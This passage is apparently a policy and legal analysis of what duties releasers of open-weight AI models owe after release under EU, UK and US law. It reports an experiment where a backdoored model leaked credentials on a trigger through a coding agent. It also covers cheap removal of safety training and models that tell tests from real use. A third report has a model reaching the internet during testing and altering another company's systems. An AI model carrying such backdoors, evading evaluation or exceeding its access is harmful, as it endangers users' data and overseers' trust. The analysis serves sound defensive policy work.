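Many releasers forbid certain uses of their models. Meta's Llama licences, for example, ban a list of harmful uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The Commission's draft guidance does not specify which licences are acceptable, but it describes open-source software as something people can use "without undue restriction". A limit on the number of users would almost certainly fail this test, as would a ban on commercial use. A ban on a short list of dangerous uses is less clear-cut, because a lawyer could argue that forbidding people to build weapons is not "undue". The Open Source Initiative's long-standing definition allows no restrictions on fields of use, and the Act's requirement that the licence provide for "all rights" is closer to that definition.

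A restrictive licence could make the releaser's duties much heavier. Suppose two companies each publish a model free of charge. The first uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and is not a manufacturer unless it monetises the model. The second adds a ban on use for surveillance and may lose that protection, because the Act treats free supply in the course of business as supply to the market. It could then have to provide security updates for years. This follows from the Act's text if weights are software, but no court or regulator has yet confirmed this reading.

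### Free weights beside paid access

Mistral AI and other developers publish some weights for free and sell access to models that run on their own servers. The paid service is usually outside the Act because, Orrick reports, software that runs remotely is generally out of scope. According to the European Commission's FAQ, there is an exception for remote processing that a product on the user's side needs in order to work.

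The status of the free weights depends on how closely they are tied to the paid service. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a supplier places open-source software on the market if it uses that software to make money from other services, as with a free VPN app in which users can pay for more servers. But a free community edition does not count as placed on the market, even when its supplier sells an almost identical paid edition.

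Downloaded weights are more like the community edition, because they run on the user's own machine and nothing in the file leads the user to the developer's paid service. A developer may well hope that free weights will attract customers, and recital 15 does mention "an intention to monetise", but in the draft's examples of paid services, users buy through the software itself. A release would be closer to the VPN if it included a chat program that sent difficult questions to the developer's paid servers.

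Under recital 15, supply can be commercial if users must agree to the processing of their personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. The draft applies this to a free fitness app that uses data for advertising. A releaser that asks for an email address before each download and uses it for marketing might therefore be placing its model on the market.

People who modify a model may also become manufacturers. CMS describes fine-tuning as a strong indicator of a substantial modification, which would give the person who did it a manufacturer's duties. That goes further than the Act, which treats a modification as substantial only if it affects compliance with the essential security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. The person must also supply the result commercially to take on those duties. Training a general model to read X-rays would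 probably be a substantial modification. Recital 39 exempts security updates that reduce risk without changing the purpose, so further training only to close a vulnerability normally would not count.

### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The AI Act regulates models directly, so it applies whether or not weights count as software. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

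Article 53(2) exempts a provider from the duties to document the model and give information to builders if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and training-data summary remain compulsory, as *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, points out.

None of the Article 53 duties is about vulnerabilities. The closest one requires providers to explain a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, and to keep that information up to date. Providers of open models are exempt, even though a company that downloads weights arguably needs the information more, because it cannot count on the developer to correct the copy it runs.

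The think tank CERRE (2025) found a similar gap. When a serious incident occurs in a system built on a model without systemic risk, the model's provider has only limited obligations to help reduce the risk afterwards. The same gap exists for uses that the AI Act does not class as high-risk.

Releasers and some of their critics also disagree about which licences qualify for the exemption. Article 53(2) lists what the provider must publish, and training data is not on the list. A model that does not qualify regains only the documentation and information duties, because the systemic-risk rules depend on its capabilities and reach. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) therefore overstates the problem with a strict definition. It says such a definition would require publishing the training data, and warns that it would exclude Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models and give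 them the full duties of systemic-risk models.

The licence's other terms are more likely to stop a model from counting as open source. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act excluded licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, or that set a maximum number of users, but left some room for narrow safety restrictions. A model with a short list of banned uses might therefore count as open source under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

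It is also unclear how making money from a model affects the exemption. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that, under recital 103, offering a model on an open repository is not in itself monetisation. The same recital excludes models that providers monetise through related services, but Article 53(2) does not mention money. inno3 describes the exemption as depending formally on the licence but in substance on whether anyone profits. A company that sells hosted access to a model it gives away therefore cannot be sure it qualifies for the exemption, which would only relieve it of paperwork.

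These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, sought to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

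### Systemic-risk models

The exemption does not apply to a systemic-risk model, however open its licence. The AI Act presumes that a model is one if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

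A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a newly discovered backdoor does not count as one until it causes such harm. A developer that receives a private report of a backdoor may have to revise its risk assessment, but Article 55 does not clearly require it to tell the authorities or the public. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report earlier, as soon as they learn that an attacker has used a vulnerability, even if no one can show what damage resulted.

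The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives more detail. The Code is voluntary, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes it as guidance for demonstrating compliance with the Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, developers should monitor their models after release, including models whose weights are public. The developer of an open-weight model cannot read users' conversations but can still use several of the methods the Code suggests, including channels for outside reports, bug bounties, and watching code repositories and social media for signs of misuse. The developer should also tell users and companies that build on the model how to report serious incidents. The developer's own initial report to the AI Office is due within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, with deadlines of up to 15 days for other kinds of harm.

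The Code's security measures protect weights from theft and sensibly end when the developer publishes the weights. As a result, Article 55's cybersecurity duty, as the Code interprets it, does not include maintaining the published model. Most of the developer's work comes before release. Its safeguards should be robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how it plans to distribute the model.

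Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order could stop further distribution but would not affect copies people already have.

### Liability for damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive can make releasers pay compensation for harm caused by vulnerabilities they fail to handle, though it does not specify how to handle them. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation if a defective product injures them, damages their private property or destroys private data, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so models released before then remain under the old rules, which did not clearly cover software.

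Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect did not exist when they released the product. They cannot use this defence if the defect results from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and supplying those updates was within their control. Recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act confirms that missing security updates could make a manufacturer liable. For open weights, a court would have to decide how far supplying updates is within the releaser's control, since the releaser may not know how to correct some flaws.

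Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the directive applies in full when a company distributes an open-weight model as part of a commercial offering or builds it into a product that earns revenue. When the model is built into a product, however, the company that sells the product is liable, and a volunteer who released the model for free keeps the exemption. The paper also predicts that hosts and cloud providers will be liable for foreseeable harm from missing safeguards, but this is doubtful for a host that only stores other people's files.

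Releasers could also argue that a bare weights file is information, which recital 13 of the directive excludes from the definition of a product. The exclusion covers "the mere source code of software". In a footnote to its draft guidance, the European Commission concludes from this that suppliers of computer code as such are not liable under the directive, though national law may still make them liable. The releasers' argument would be much weaker for weights that come with software to run them, because together they look like an AI system.

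### British and American rules

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is more specific about vulnerabilities than the AI Act. Under the code, developers should publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, provide security updates where possible, and notify the organisations that run their systems. They also need a plan for reducing risks that they cannot fix with an update. The code covers both open-source and proprietary models. ETSI, a European standards body, has since based a technical specification on the code, followed by a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard are voluntary unless a contract or a law requires them.

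California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It makes no exception for open weights. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report that includes a way to contact the developer. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. SB 53 does not require developers to repair released models or publish advisories about them.

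New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The US federal government's review of new models is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight releases, so it does not require their developers to disclose flaws or supply updates.

### Five releasers

The table shows the likely position of five releasers under EU law, assuming that weights count as software and that each releaser uses a standard open-source licence.

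| Releaser | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who fine-tunes a model | None | Usually none | None if non-commercial |
| University that publishes a research model | None for a single release | None if the research exemption applies | Usually none |
| Foundation that maintains a general-purpose model | Steward duties from December 2027 | Copyright policy and training-data summary | Usually none |
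| Company that also sells hosted access | Probably steward duties from December 2027 for the free weights | The same two duties, possibly also documentation and information for builders | Possible |
| Developer of a systemic-risk model | Depends on how it earns money | All of Articles 53 and 55 | Possible |

Hobbyists have the clearest position. An individual cannot be a steward, and *OSS and the CRA* (2025), from the open-source security group OpenSSF, tells maintainers that nobody becomes a steward or a manufacturer by default. According to Orrick, the final guidance leaves an individual's free version outside the CRA even if the same person sells a paid one. Under the AI Act, the Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change used more than about a third of the original training computation, which is far more than a home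 computer can supply.

Under the draft guidance, a hobbyist can accept donations that exceed the project's costs, but giving releases or security fixes only to donors amounts to charging a price. Someone who offers the newest version of a model only to paying subscribers might therefore already have a manufacturer's reporting duties.

A university that publishes a model with a paper and does not support it afterwards is not a steward, because a steward gives sustained support. It could become one if it maintained the model for years as a component for industry. The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that lawmakers did not take into account how researchers publish. Researchers often post models on Hugging Face, where anyone can use them, and a licence that permits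 commercial use makes it harder to say that research is the only purpose. If the exemption does not apply, the university would have to ask whether the model is general-purpose, which many small research models would not be, and whether publishing it was a commercial activity.

A foundation is the most natural steward under the Cyber Resilience Act, particularly if it also publishes training data and code, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models. Publishing these avoids the dispute about what a model's source code is. The Act also makes an allowance for non-profit earnings, which the draft guidance applies to a free browser that makes money from partnerships with search engines. The allowance would presumably also cover a foundation that sells hosted access. However, inno3 warns that the exemptions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and the liability directive do not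 match, so the foundation could still count as a commercial supplier under either of the other two laws. The Cyber Resilience Act currently requires nothing of the foundation as a steward.

A company that releases open weights and also sells access to the model faces the most uncertainty. It is probably a steward of the free weights if their licence is open-source and the download is not linked to the paid service. If it also sells an enterprise edition that customers install themselves, it is the manufacturer of that edition and already has to report exploited vulnerabilities. If the licence on the free weights restricts use, it may be their manufacturer too. Its liability is also uncertain, because a court could decide that it gave the weights away in the course of its business even though nobody paid for them.

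The developer of a systemic-risk model has the most duties, but few concern repair. It must assess risks and report serious incidents, and it must also comply with SB 53 if it used enough computation. Suppose a researcher privately tells this developer about an unexploited backdoor in a model it released last year. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 clearly requires the developer to publish a corrected version or warn people who downloaded the old one. Only the Cyber Resilience Act would, from December 2027, if the weights are software and the developer is their manufacturer.

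## The case for few or light duties after release

A releaser that learns of a backdoor in a model it released last year often has no legal duty to correct it or warn anyone. Some supporters of open weights would change little, because they think the companies that build models into products are better placed to prevent harm. Under a more moderate position, releasers would have roughly the duties that the EU gives open-source software stewards.

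### Leaving the work to deployers

People, not the model, choose what data it can read, which tools it can use and whether it may act without approval. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026) argues that each of them should answer for the choices they controlled. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, and describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights. One company usually controls a closed model's weights, access and updates. Open weights divide that control among the developer, the host and the deployer. Deployers decide, for example, what the system logs and which actions need a person's approval.

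A deployer can make a model's flaw harmless even if the flaw stays in the weights permanently. Suppose a coding agent, a program that uses a model to write and run code, produces a command that would wipe a database. The command does damage only if the agent has a tool to run it and an account with permission to delete. Similarly, if an agent proposes deleting an article from a website, the site's software determines whether it can and whether anyone can restore the article. The model's releaser sets none of these permissions and probably does not know that the database or the website exists.

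A flaw's severity also depends on how the model is deployed. A model that obeys instructions hidden in a document is a nuisance in a tool that only writes summaries, but dangerous in an agent that can send email. A releaser could not rate such a flaw correctly for every product that contains the model.

Buytaert once wanted an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He dropped the idea because the agency approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. He now prefers to compare AI with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. For AI, he would make developers responsible for testing and release decisions, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders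 for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He also worries that rules only the largest AI companies can satisfy would protect those companies from competition.

The comparison with cars leaves out recalls. American car makers must notify owners of safety defects and repair them for free, sometimes years after the sale. A releaser cannot recall weights, but it can often notify people.

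Buytaert's Drupal example supports the same conclusion. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, he holds the site's owner responsible, not the project. But when someone privately reports a vulnerability in Drupal's code, the project's security team keeps it confidential while preparing a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Buytaert writes that the same distinction applies to AI, yet the duties he lists for model developers end at release. By his own principle, they should go a little further, because after release a developer still controls the model's official page, knows how it trained the model, and decides whether to release a corrected version.

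### Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice to companies

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint paper that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 for companies that run open-weight models. According to Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies warn that an organisation running a model on its own machines may have to supply the security controls that a hosted model's provider would otherwise handle. The joint paper groups 30 types of risk under five headings, from cybersecurity to bias. Open and closed models share many of these risks, but closed models often come with guardrails and monitoring, while open ones often come as model files alone, with safety behaviour that anyone can remove.

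The paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior". Before testing a model, they should use its cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the one the developer published. Someone may have fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model, which can weaken its protections without noticeably reducing its task performance. Testing only shows how a model behaves, so it cannot establish where the file came from. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

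This practical advice supports Buytaert's view that much of the security work happens downstream, though it is not a proposal for how the law should divide responsibility. The advice also depends on releasers, because a company can check a signature only if the releaser signed the file. A valid signature does not mean the model is sound. The original DeepSeek-R1 weights would pass such a check, but the model would still write less secure code for customers in Tibet.

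NVIDIA applies similar reasoning to agents in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, writing that safety depends on identity, permissions, guardrails and logs, and not only on whether the weights are open. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) adds that the harness, the software that lets a model observe its surroundings and act on them, determines how an agent behaves in practice. The foundation reports that systems of several smaller models have often outperformed a larger one because of how developers connected them. The releaser of one of those smaller models would have little idea what the whole system could do.

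Open-source developers have long worked on the principle of "no warranties, no liabilities", and OpenSSF wants to preserve it under the Cyber Resilience Act. Projects could publish machine-readable security information, and manufacturers, who carry the legal responsibility, would use it when checking components. OpenSSF insists that taking part must stay voluntary and must not shift any legal risk to the project.

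### The industry letter of July 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the best-known recent defence of open weights, contains little about vulnerabilities in released models. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published it on 24 July. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed at that point. Buytaert later counted more than 230 signatories.

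They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that openness lets many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. They ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They do not name any duty for releasers after release, such as reading reports of flaws.

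This doesn't show that the signatories considered and rejected such duties. They were responding to the threat of restrictions on publishing models, and the other side of the debate also focused on release. Buytaert recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban on open weights and called for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Needs One Open Home*, a sympathetic commentary, described the letter as a statement of intent, with principles broad enough for companies that define openness very differently. The Linux Foundation signed the letter and, three days later, listed coordinated vulnerability handling among the practices that AI now needs.

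The claim that many teams can repair a model also needs support. Tse and colleagues note that openness doesn't automatically improve security, because the benefits depend on whether people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. If ten companies find the same flaw and each adds its own filter, their products are safer, but everyone else using the model still has the flaw.

### What deployers cannot do alone

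A deployer usually cannot retrain the model. It lacks the original training data, and Tse and colleagues point out that even running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A small company that builds a customer service tool on such a model has neither.

The deployer may also never hear of the flaw. A provider that hosts a model has contracts with its customers and can correct the model on its own servers. Companies that host open weights themselves may lack the provider's technical protections and any promise to cover their losses, as the law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). The releaser often does not know who these companies are. If a researcher reports a flaw privately and the releaser does nothing, every deployer keeps using the model as before.

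Testing does not reliably make up for this. Markovic describes an experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which hid a backdoor in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, the model disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. They concluded that almost none of the tools companies run today would detect such a backdoor. The experiment covered only one small model, but a deployer that does not know the trigger has little reason to test for it.

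Supporters of deployer responsibility can reply that a deployer can reduce the agent's permissions, put a filter in front of the model or switch to another model, all without retraining anything. In ProjectDiscovery's experiment, an agent without access to the credentials could not have disclosed them. This reply works well when the harm comes from an action the deployer can block, but less well when the harm is in the model's answers. A company can scan generated code for weaknesses, but it would not think to compare the code written for Tibetan customers with the rest unless someone had told it about that flaw.

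The reply is weaker on the lack of information. Researchers can publish what they find, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1, and Tse and colleagues suggest shared early-warning systems across the industry. But after a private report, either the finder or the releaser has to put the information into those systems, and the finder may have agreed to stay silent while waiting for an answer. The objection is therefore a good reason to make releasers pass on what they know, though it does not show that they must repair models.

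### From software steward to model releaser

Steward-like duties would meet that need without requiring releasers to guarantee a repair. No one appears to have proposed a steward role for open-weight models, so the case for it here rests on the software precedent in the Cyber Resilience Act.

A releaser under such a regime would publish a policy on how it handles vulnerabilities and give a contact address for reports. It would share what it learns with hosts, deployers and other developers, and help authorities that ask. It could not be fined. The contact address goes slightly beyond the Act, which requires no particular channel from stewards.

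Several existing documents set out duties close to a steward's. For models in their lowest risk category, Tse and colleagues expect documentation and some monitoring of a model's effects through any available feedback channels. Staff of Z.AI, which releases large open models, helped write that framework, so at least one major releaser accepts the principle. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants developers and open-source communities to tell users about the risks and security responsibilities of a downloaded model. The European standard EN 304 223 goes further than a steward's duties by also expecting developers to supply patches where possible, as HackerOne notes in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*.

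One argument for light duties compares releasers of weights to stewards of open-source software. Stewards have light duties because they give software away, depend on other people to write it, and can count on manufacturers to repair it in finished products. The software is also open to public inspection, and the duties cost little. If releasers are in the same position, they should have similar duties. The comparison is closer on some of these points than on others.

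According to OpenUK's *Cyber Regulation Report 2026* (2026), the software steward role followed an eighteen-month campaign by open-source groups on behalf of foundations and volunteers who neither sold their code nor profited from it. A university or foundation that gives a model away has the same claim to leniency. The claim is weaker for NVIDIA, which sells the chips that models run on, and for Mistral AI, which sells hosted access. Companies can be software stewards too, so size alone does not rule out the comparison, but a large company has the resources to do more. In 2023 Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* recommended basic transparency duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for advanced ones, on the grounds that the organisations behind advanced models can often bear a higher burden.

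**Depending on others for the work.** The analogy is weakest here. The Act asks stewards to encourage good vulnerability handling because a foundation often cannot order volunteers to write a patch. Rybczynska (2025) explains in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that even this overstates a steward's authority, because many projects write their own security policies and the steward provides coordination and infrastructure. A company that releases a model has usually trained it with its own staff and can tell them to investigate a report, so it does not need a rule designed for organisations that cannot. A foundation that supports a model built by volunteers is much closer to the software case.

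A steward also supports a project that people are still working on. Many models are finished products, and the team that trained one may already be working on its successor, which could leave nobody to carry out a vulnerability handling policy.

The Act requires manufacturers that repair an open-source component to send their fixes back to its maintainer. This duty does not carry over easily to open-weight models. A deployer that deals with a model's flaw by adding a filter protects only its own product and has no patch that the releaser could merge into the weights. If it fine-tunes the model instead, it creates a derivative, which others would have to test before relying on it. How many flaws anyone can repair in the weights is a separate question.

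Anyone can read open-source code, find the faulty line and propose a correction. With open weights, outsiders can test a model more thoroughly than they could through a hosted service, and Tse and colleagues point out that they can attack it with the same tools real attackers would use. But they usually cannot trace a suspicious behaviour to the training data, because the releaser has not published it. An authority investigating a possible backdoor might need to know which dataset introduced it and which other models the developer trained on that data. Only the releaser can answer that, so a duty to cooperate is more useful for models than for software.

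A policy and a monitored email address cost far less than retraining a model. Open Future considered documentation duties relatively easy for open models to meet, because well-run open-source projects already write documentation. Answering vulnerability reports takes more time, and some small developers may struggle with it, but the same reasoning largely applies.

The analogy therefore makes a good case for minimum duties that every organised releaser could meet, but it does not show that a large company should owe no more than a foundation.

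### Whether duties without fines would work

Critics can object that a duty nobody enforces will change little. In *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, the law firm BCLP doubts how effective a software steward's policy will be when developers do not have to patch anything. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expected that AI developers might not voluntarily assess risks properly or act on the results, and wanted governments to be able to enforce this. They were writing about duties before release, when a developer that wants permission to publish has a strong reason to cooperate, which it no longer has once the model is out.

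Open Future warned that the AI Act's exemption for open models rewards developers who choose an open licence mainly to avoid documentation. A light steward regime for models could create the same incentive if it replaced heavier duties.

Defenders of light duties can reply that releasers face pressures other than fines. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an authority can order a steward to take corrective action, and an authority with similar power over releasers could make them publish their policies or post warnings. Researchers can also hold a releaser to a policy it has published. Manufacturers must take care when choosing components, so they have a reason to prefer models whose releasers answer reports. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly tell companies to count a missing signature as a risk. Exempting releasers from fines may make them more open, because a developer that fears a penalty has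 a reason not to write down what it knows.

Pressure from customers is probably weaker than this reply suggests. Nguyen and colleagues found thousands of public projects that referenced models already flagged as unsafe. Evidently, many developers do not check. There is some evidence that releasers will act without a legal duty. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, citing the model's potential for misuse. But that decision was about release, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a flaw reported a year later.

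Fines could matter to a company with revenue in Europe, but not to someone who uploads a merged model from an anonymous account and never logs in again. Enforcing a duty would make little difference in that case, and only the host can still put a warning on the model's page.

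## The case for stronger duties

Some critics of light duties want duties closer to a manufacturer's for companies that publish weights as part of their business, or for developers of the most capable models. Others think duties after release come too late because nobody can recall the weights, and would put most of the effort into testing before release.

### Releasers as manufacturers

A releaser with a manufacturer's duties would report exploited flaws to the authorities, supply a fix or mitigation within a set time, support each model for a minimum period, and face fines if it failed. Since some flaws in weights may have no fix, the most defensible version of these duties would let a releaser meet the deadline with a mitigation and a clear warning. After CrowdStrike's report on DeepSeek-R1, for example, DeepSeek would have had to warn users that the model wrote less secure code for some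 customers, even if the company could not explain why.

Nobody seems to have proposed this whole package for open weights, but Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues for the principle behind it in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He regards publishing the weights as a separate business decision that should not excuse a developer from reducing a model's foreseeable risks. He wants Congress to require risk assessment and mitigation before and after deployment. One of his examples is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, an outside testing company's misconfiguration let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it had opened the model to customers. Meta was planning to publish the weights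 of the next version, which MacCarthy thinks should not be held to a lower standard.

Companies often benefit from releasing weights for free. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that a company may publish a model to encourage others to adopt it, or to increase demand for its other products. However, almost every company that publishes free software hopes to gain something from it, so a rule that counted every indirect benefit would cover nearly all of them. EU lawmakers also deliberately let companies fund open-source projects without being treated as manufacturers.

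A better reason for stronger duties is that the releaser knows more about the model than deployers do. Its training data and test records let it investigate a report once for all deployers, who would otherwise each have to repeat the work with less information. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models support a large share of applications, one unresolved flaw can cause many products to fail together.

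The burden falls on companies that cannot repair the model. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a ten-person firm that builds an open model into its product may have 24 hours to report that attackers are exploiting a flaw it cannot locate, while the model's developer does not have to reply to the firm's questions.

Anthropic (2026), which sells closed models, proposes the most detailed duties in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The framework would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Publishing the weights would not exempt them. They would have to test for four catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines would rise with repeated violations and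 with worldwide revenue.

Anthropic also suggests letting a regulator, possibly through the courts, stop a developer from deploying further models until it corrects a violation. This would work on open-weight releasers because they usually want to publish a successor.

Like a manufacturer's duties, these include reporting and fines, but Anthropic proposes no repair deadline or support period. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident also suits closed models better, because it includes the theft of weights and their unauthorised, malicious modification, which hardly apply once anyone may copy and change the weights. A flaw that a researcher reports privately would not normally count as an incident until it had caused serious harm.

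The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would also require reports of critical safety incidents, according to CFO Dive. In comments on a separate proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that this term is hard to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. The Cyber Resilience Act's trigger, active exploitation, is narrower and easier to apply, so advocates of stronger duties for releasers would do better to borrow it.

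Fines also require a record of what the releaser knew. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that AI has made software flaws easy to find, so security now depends on the share of known flaws a company fixes before release. Nobody measures that share, and liability, insurance and procurement rules cannot work properly until someone does. The same applies to models. A regulator could hardly punish a releaser for neglecting a flaw without knowing when the releaser learned of it, so a duty to keep a list of known, unfixed flaws would have to come before any fines.

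### Where to draw the line

Lawmakers would have to decide which releasers these duties cover. The obvious measures are revenue, training compute, capability and downloads, but each misclassifies some models.

Stronger duties could depend on revenue, since a company with high revenue can pay engineers to handle reports and a fine gives it a reason to do so. But a laboratory that earns very little can publish a model that thousands of products depend on. Anthropic's alternative test, spending on research, would cover laboratories that spend heavily before they earn, but not a small team whose popular model was cheap to develop. A test based on revenue alone would also impose the same duties on a rich company's minor research model as on its flagship, and the company might stop publishing minor models.

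**Training compute.** Developers can measure compute before training starts, and the EU already uses it to identify systemic-risk models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the link between compute and capability weakens as training methods become more efficient. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that stripping a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power, so the most dangerous modifications fall far below any compute threshold.

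Compute is an even poorer indicator of ordinary security flaws. The popular sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues studied uses an unsafe file format, yet its training would fall far below 10²⁵ calculations.

Toh and Jain would rely mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons or can copy itself without help. These tests are closest to the harm that regulators worry about, but they are expensive and their results can be misleading. Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Developers also train models on so much text that it may already include the questions in a standard benchmark.

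A threshold can also rise as models improve. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the voluntary US review covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. A model could fall below such a threshold within a year while companies were still using it. A moving threshold makes sense for deciding which new models to test, but not which released models still need security support.

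None of these proposals uses downloads, although they come closest to showing how many people a flaw could affect. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A download threshold would treat them alike. It would also miss copies on other platforms and count a download by a company with a million customers the same as one by a student. Download numbers are unknown at release, so a hobbyist whose model became popular could suddenly acquire a manufacturer's duties.

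These errors remain when measures are combined. Anthropic requires a developer to exceed both the compute threshold and one of the financial thresholds, which spares small companies but would leave out a dangerous model made by one. Toh and Jain place a system in the highest tier indicated by any one of their criteria, which include how independently it acts and where people use it. Their approach would catch that model, along with many weaker ones. For vulnerability handling, it makes more sense to match the measure to the duty. The developer's ability to pay is relevant to a repair deadline, and the model's capability is relevant to a duty to test before release.

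### Testing before the weights are public

Before release, a developer can still change the model for every future user. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because release is irreversible, every step before it matters more.

A basic safety test checks whether a model refuses to answer dangerous questions. This test is not enough for open-weight models, because other people can remove the refusals. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing time. A good result for the original model is therefore weak evidence that its derivatives are safe.

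Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models before release. A developer would fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, edit its weights and measure the worst it can then do. It would compare the result with what people can already do using existing models and tools to find the release's marginal risk. If the risk is too high, the developer still has options that it will lose after release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training again. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

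OpenAI ran tests of this kind on its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025 after a delay for further safety work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not add substantially to the danger.

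*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues that this approach has two weaknesses. The point of comparison keeps changing, and OpenAI judged its own model by its own framework with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk can accumulate over several releases, even if each one looks acceptable.

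Tests before release also find mainly what the testers look for. A developer checking whether a model would help with biological weapons would have had little reason to try the prompts about Tibet that exposed DeepSeek-R1's weaker code. Testing reduces the number of flaws that reach the public, but someone still has to deal with the rest, so MacCarthy's demand for duties both before and after deployment is more convincing than a demand for only one of them.

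### Tiers of release

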